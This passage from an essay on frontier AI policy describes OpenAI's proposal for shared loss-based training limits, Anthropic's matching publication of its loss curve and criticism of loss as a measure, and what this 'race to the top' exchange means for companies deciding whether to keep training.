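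Pachocki suggests that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and that each promise not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Because the condition is a safety milestone, a company could keep the promise without guessing what its rivals were doing. It would still lose ground if they ignored the limit.

On 4 December Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own loss curve "in kind". Zarkesh had feared that Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI would lead it to dismiss such gestures, but this time it didn't. Kaplan also described drawbacks to using loss as the measure. It doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica,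 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. A company that had reached its limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, or use the wait to find better training methods. OpenAI also used its own code as the test text, so companies would need a common test that none of them had trained on.

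This exchange is the clearest case of one frontier company's openness leading another to match it, because Kaplan says he was responding to Pachocki. OpenAI, the rival from which Anthropic most often distinguishes itself, moved first, and the response took 12 days. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did" (in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Amodei can claim some of the credit, since Pachocki linked to Amodei's September essay when writing about shared safety measures. But if OpenAI can also start a race to the top, such a race depends less on Anthropic.

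The exchange also shows that a company gives up bargaining power over its rivals by closing. Anthropic could answer OpenAI because it had a loss curve of its own, and only a company still training frontier models can offer to stop if a rival does too. Dickens's company would be unable to make that offer after it closed, while one that stays can make it repeatedly, to several rivals, for as long as they believe it would keep its word.
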